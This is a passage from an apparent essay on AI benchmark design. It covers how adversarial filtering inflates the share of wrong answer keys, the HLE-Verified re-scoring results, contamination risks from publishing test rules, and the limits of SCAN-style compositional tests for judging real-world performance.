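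A filter that keeps only questions models are marked wrong on raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before expert review, which can remove some of them.

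Later checks did find many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the entire benchmark. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. (Some repairs concerned only the explanation that came with an answer.) They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs:

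| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Questions with a repaired problem or answer, original | The same questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The repairs raised every score but left the overall order of these four models unchanged. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find and repair errors, so some of the gain could come from answer keys that shifted towards the answers models tend to give.

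Models used to build a test could also gain an advantage on it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks for this by comparing scores after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. The comparison is limited because only three of the 18 models came from families not used in the filtering.

Filtering is still useful for finding weaknesses, and the resulting test can be hard for good reasons. But a low score on it is poor evidence about generalisation until someone has checked, for each item, that the answer key is correct and that the training data supports the answer.

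### Objections to a fixed design

Critics can object that the designer's assumed bias is arbitrary. In the command language, it largely determines how much of the test counts as supported:

| Assumption about the learner | Test commands with a single answer |
|---|---|
| A word can mean something different in every command | 0 of 23 |
| The stated bias | 15 of 23 |
| The stated bias, and "twice" and "thrice" repeat the same part of a command | 23 of 23 |

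No amount of planning removes this choice, but a published design makes it visible, and anyone can rerun the reference learner with other assumptions.

Researchers can also build the bias into a model, as Jabbar and colleagues recommend, and see how much it helps. Camposampiero and colleagues did this by giving each image attribute its own network, which raised average accuracy by about 21% over the best ordinary architecture. They don't claim that this makes the attributes fully independent inside the model, so an imperfect version of the bias could explain the remaining errors.

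If a test's design is published, a developer could use its rules to generate every command, including the held-out ones, and train a model on them. For a network trained from scratch, the designer can forbid this by fixing the training set. For a pretrained model, the designer can publish the rules but randomly assign invented words to them after the model has been trained.

A model may still have learned from practice that count words repeat the whole phrase. The designer can control for this by making two versions of the language. In one, "walk left twice" means LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, and in the other it means LTURN WALK WALK, with the training example changed to match. Only a model that uses the training example can do well on both versions. A model that always repeats the whole phrase would average 50% on the "twice" stratum across the two.

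Publication doesn't always make a test easy. SCAN has been public since 2017, but Fu and Liu found that two pretrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored only 12–18% on its test of longer commands after ordinary fine-tuning, and 18–23% after reinforcement learning. (These are small models by current standards.)

Repeated use of a public test may also do less harm to rankings than to scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. When another team collected new images in the same way, models scored 11–14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, although one would expect it to be larger if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the test.

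A fair distribution may omit requests that users will make, and this objection is harder to answer. People who say "run right twice" will probably also say "run right thrice", but the supported part of the test excludes the second command. A system could score 100% on the supported part and still fail on ordinary requests. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, a conclusion about how a system will perform in use needs its own evidence, which a designer can get by sampling real requests and scoring them separately.

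Searching for failures is a poor substitute for that sample. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that inputs optimised to make a model fail generally differ from the unusual cases that arise in real use, unless users are trying to make it fail.

A designer can also carry out the procedure only partly on natural data. Camposampiero and colleagues' method requires labels for the attributes that generate each example, and the procedure works for the command language because its designer wrote all the rules. Nobody has a complete list of the rules of English. A designer working with ordinary text can therefore publish routes for particular constructions, but can't show that no other route leads to a different answer.
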